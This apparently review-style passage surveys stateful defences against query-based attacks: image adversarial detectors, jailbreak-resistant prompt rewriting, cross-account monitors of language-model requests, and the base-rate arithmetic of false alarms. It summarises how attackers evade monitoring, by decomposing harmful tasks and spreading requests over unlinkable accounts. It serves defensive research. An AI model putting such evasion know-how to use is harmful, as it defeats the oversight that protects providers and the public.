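*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing recent queries and comparing each new one with them. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, placing similar-looking images close together. If the average distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours falls below a threshold, the system flags the query and can block the account. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images sent in random order.

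*Blacklight* (2020) found that an earlier detector caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, partly because it cleared its memory after each detection, which a persistent attacker with several accounts could exploit. Blacklight instead compares compact fingerprints of the pixels, which takes much less computation. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this type have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Loosening the similarity threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent queries.

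*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes, however, that some known attacks get past Blacklight, and that a harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera, can look like an attack.

### Detection across requests to language models

Text requests are harder to compare, because two of them can share few words and still mean the same thing. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, avoided the comparison by putting a small model in front of the main one to rewrite incoming prompts. Whenever the main model refuses, the small model updates itself to make refusals of similar prompts more likely, so an attacker's failed attempts strengthen the defence.

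In one set of tests, a safety classifier's score for an automated attack fell from 0.67 with no defence to 0.40 with the rewriting model, and to 0.23 when that model kept learning. The method needs no account information, but it treats every refused prompt as harmful, so a model that wrongly refused a harmless question might become more likely to refuse similar ones.

Most of the other recent work concerns decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. In configuration search, by contrast, each request is usually harmful when read alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared detection of jailbreak prompts and split-up questions in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They used AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A standard classifier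 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on split-up questions. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. A search that repeats an openly harmful request should therefore be easier to detect than decomposition.

They then tested a detector that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of as many as 400, and had a language model read them together. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, AUC on the split-up questions rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained classifier, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A history seems to help most when the model reading it can work out how the prompts are connected. False alarms still rose considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's activity.

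A provider can also look for patterns that span several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model checks whether the related conversations belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

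The team hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic and compared the new monitor with one that reads a single conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Single-conversation monitor | Cross-account monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.0% of campaigns caught, 2.72% false alarms | 81.1% to 87.2% caught, 2.35% to 3.09% false alarms |
| 100 | 55% caught, 1.47% false alarms | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false alarms |

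The improvement is modest, and both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, which is a lenient standard. A false alarm was a harmless conversation with at least one blocked request. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would block requests in 14,700 of them.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. Six testers attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They tended to reuse variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up. This is the most direct evidence that grouping requests can expose a search, although the testers' attacks were less repetitive than Best-of-N.

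In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assumed that the provider knows nothing about who sent each request. They trained one network to place the pieces of a harmful task close together, and used a second, unchanged network to avoid flagging people who merely ask about the same subject. On 3.62 million requests, the system detected more than 76% of the harmful tasks with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. They report that the success rate of attackers who adapted to the system fell to 18%.

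### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because attackers are so rare. If a share $\pi$ of accounts belongs to attackers, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the proportion of flagged accounts that are really attackers is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a service has 1 million accounts, 100 of them run by attackers, a detector that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other customers would flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 other customers. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. Reducing false alarms could raise that share substantially, while catching the one remaining attacker would barely change it.

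| Detection | False alarms | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 76% | 0.2% | 76 | 2,000 | 4% |
| 65.8% | 1.47% | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |

The last two rows apply the rates from TwinGate and the cross-account monitor to this imaginary service. They are only illustrations, since neither study measured false alarms per account. The unit matters because false alarms on single requests add up, as a judge's errors do in a long search, so an active customer is much more likely to be flagged at least once than any single request is.

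Commercial tools have the same problem even when abuse is much more common. *SITO* (2026) tested a text-safety service on deliberately difficult examples. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct in three categories: social engineering, bullying and recruiting people to move stolen money. In three other categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English examples. But each category had fewer than 120 such examples, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct.

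A weak flag can still be useful if the provider treats it as a reason to look more closely. Suppose a second check catches 99% of the attackers it examines and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent accounts. Of the 1,099 flagged accounts in the example, it would confirm 98 attackers and about 10 innocent accounts, so 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. This only works if the two checks make different mistakes. Reviewing every flagged account by hand for 15 minutes would take about 275 hours, which is feasible for a large company. The arithmetic also supports OpenAI's practice of starting with delays and warnings and removing access only later.

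### Testers and developers who look like attackers

A detector is more likely to flag safety researchers and developers than other innocent users. Safety researchers repeatedly send public collections of harmful requests to a model, and developers' prompt optimisers send a fixed set of questions under one system prompt after another. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to test their products with the kinds of input that someone trying to break them would use. A developer who follows that advice thoroughly will produce near-identical requests, refusals and systematic changes of settings.

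The content of the requests distinguishes some legitimate searches from attacks. Someone tuning a customer-service assistant will mostly send harmless questions, which the model will answer. Content may not distinguish a security researcher from an attacker at all, since both can ask for the same thing.

The verification programmes that give some customers looser controls can help here, because they establish who a customer is before the requests arrive. If 900 of the 1,000 innocent accounts flagged in the example belonged to testers the provider had already verified, the provider could set those flags aside. About half of the remaining flags would then be correct, with no change to the detector.

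Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, each approval covers a particular person or service, project and model, so the same tester can still set off the checks when working outside that scope. Narrow approvals are less convenient, but they limit the damage if someone steals an approved customer's access key. Because approvals are narrow, a provider should also keep some monitoring in place for approved customers.

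### What monitoring misses

An attacker may spread requests over many accounts. When Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did this with hacking tasks, a standard monitor caught them a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Many people's requests can also reach the provider through one customer, such as a reseller or a company that builds products on the model. Unless that customer passes on user identifiers, the provider can't tell whether the requests come from one persistent user or many curious ones.

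In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied tasks split into requests that each look legitimate, sent from accounts the provider can't link to one another. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary requests. They argue that better software can't fully solve the problem, and that a provider also needs something such as reliable links between identities, a barrier to creating new ones, or control over how customers use the answers. OpenAI similarly advises developers to have users register, and says that asking for a credit card or an identity document reduces risk further.

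The result is less discouraging for detecting configuration search. Sun, Zhao and colleagues assume that no single request reveals the attacker, but a search usually repeats a request that a classifier can recognise as harmful by itself. A provider that can't connect the accounts can still block individual requests, but it loses the extra evidence from the accounts' combined history.

Privacy arrangements limit that evidence too. When nobody keeps a customer's requests, the provider can only judge each one as it arrives. Storing them under the customer's control may restore much of the information needed for monitoring, but both companies' systems are new, and neither announcement includes detection or false alarm rates.

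None of this applies to local inference, because the developer of a downloaded model never sees the requests.
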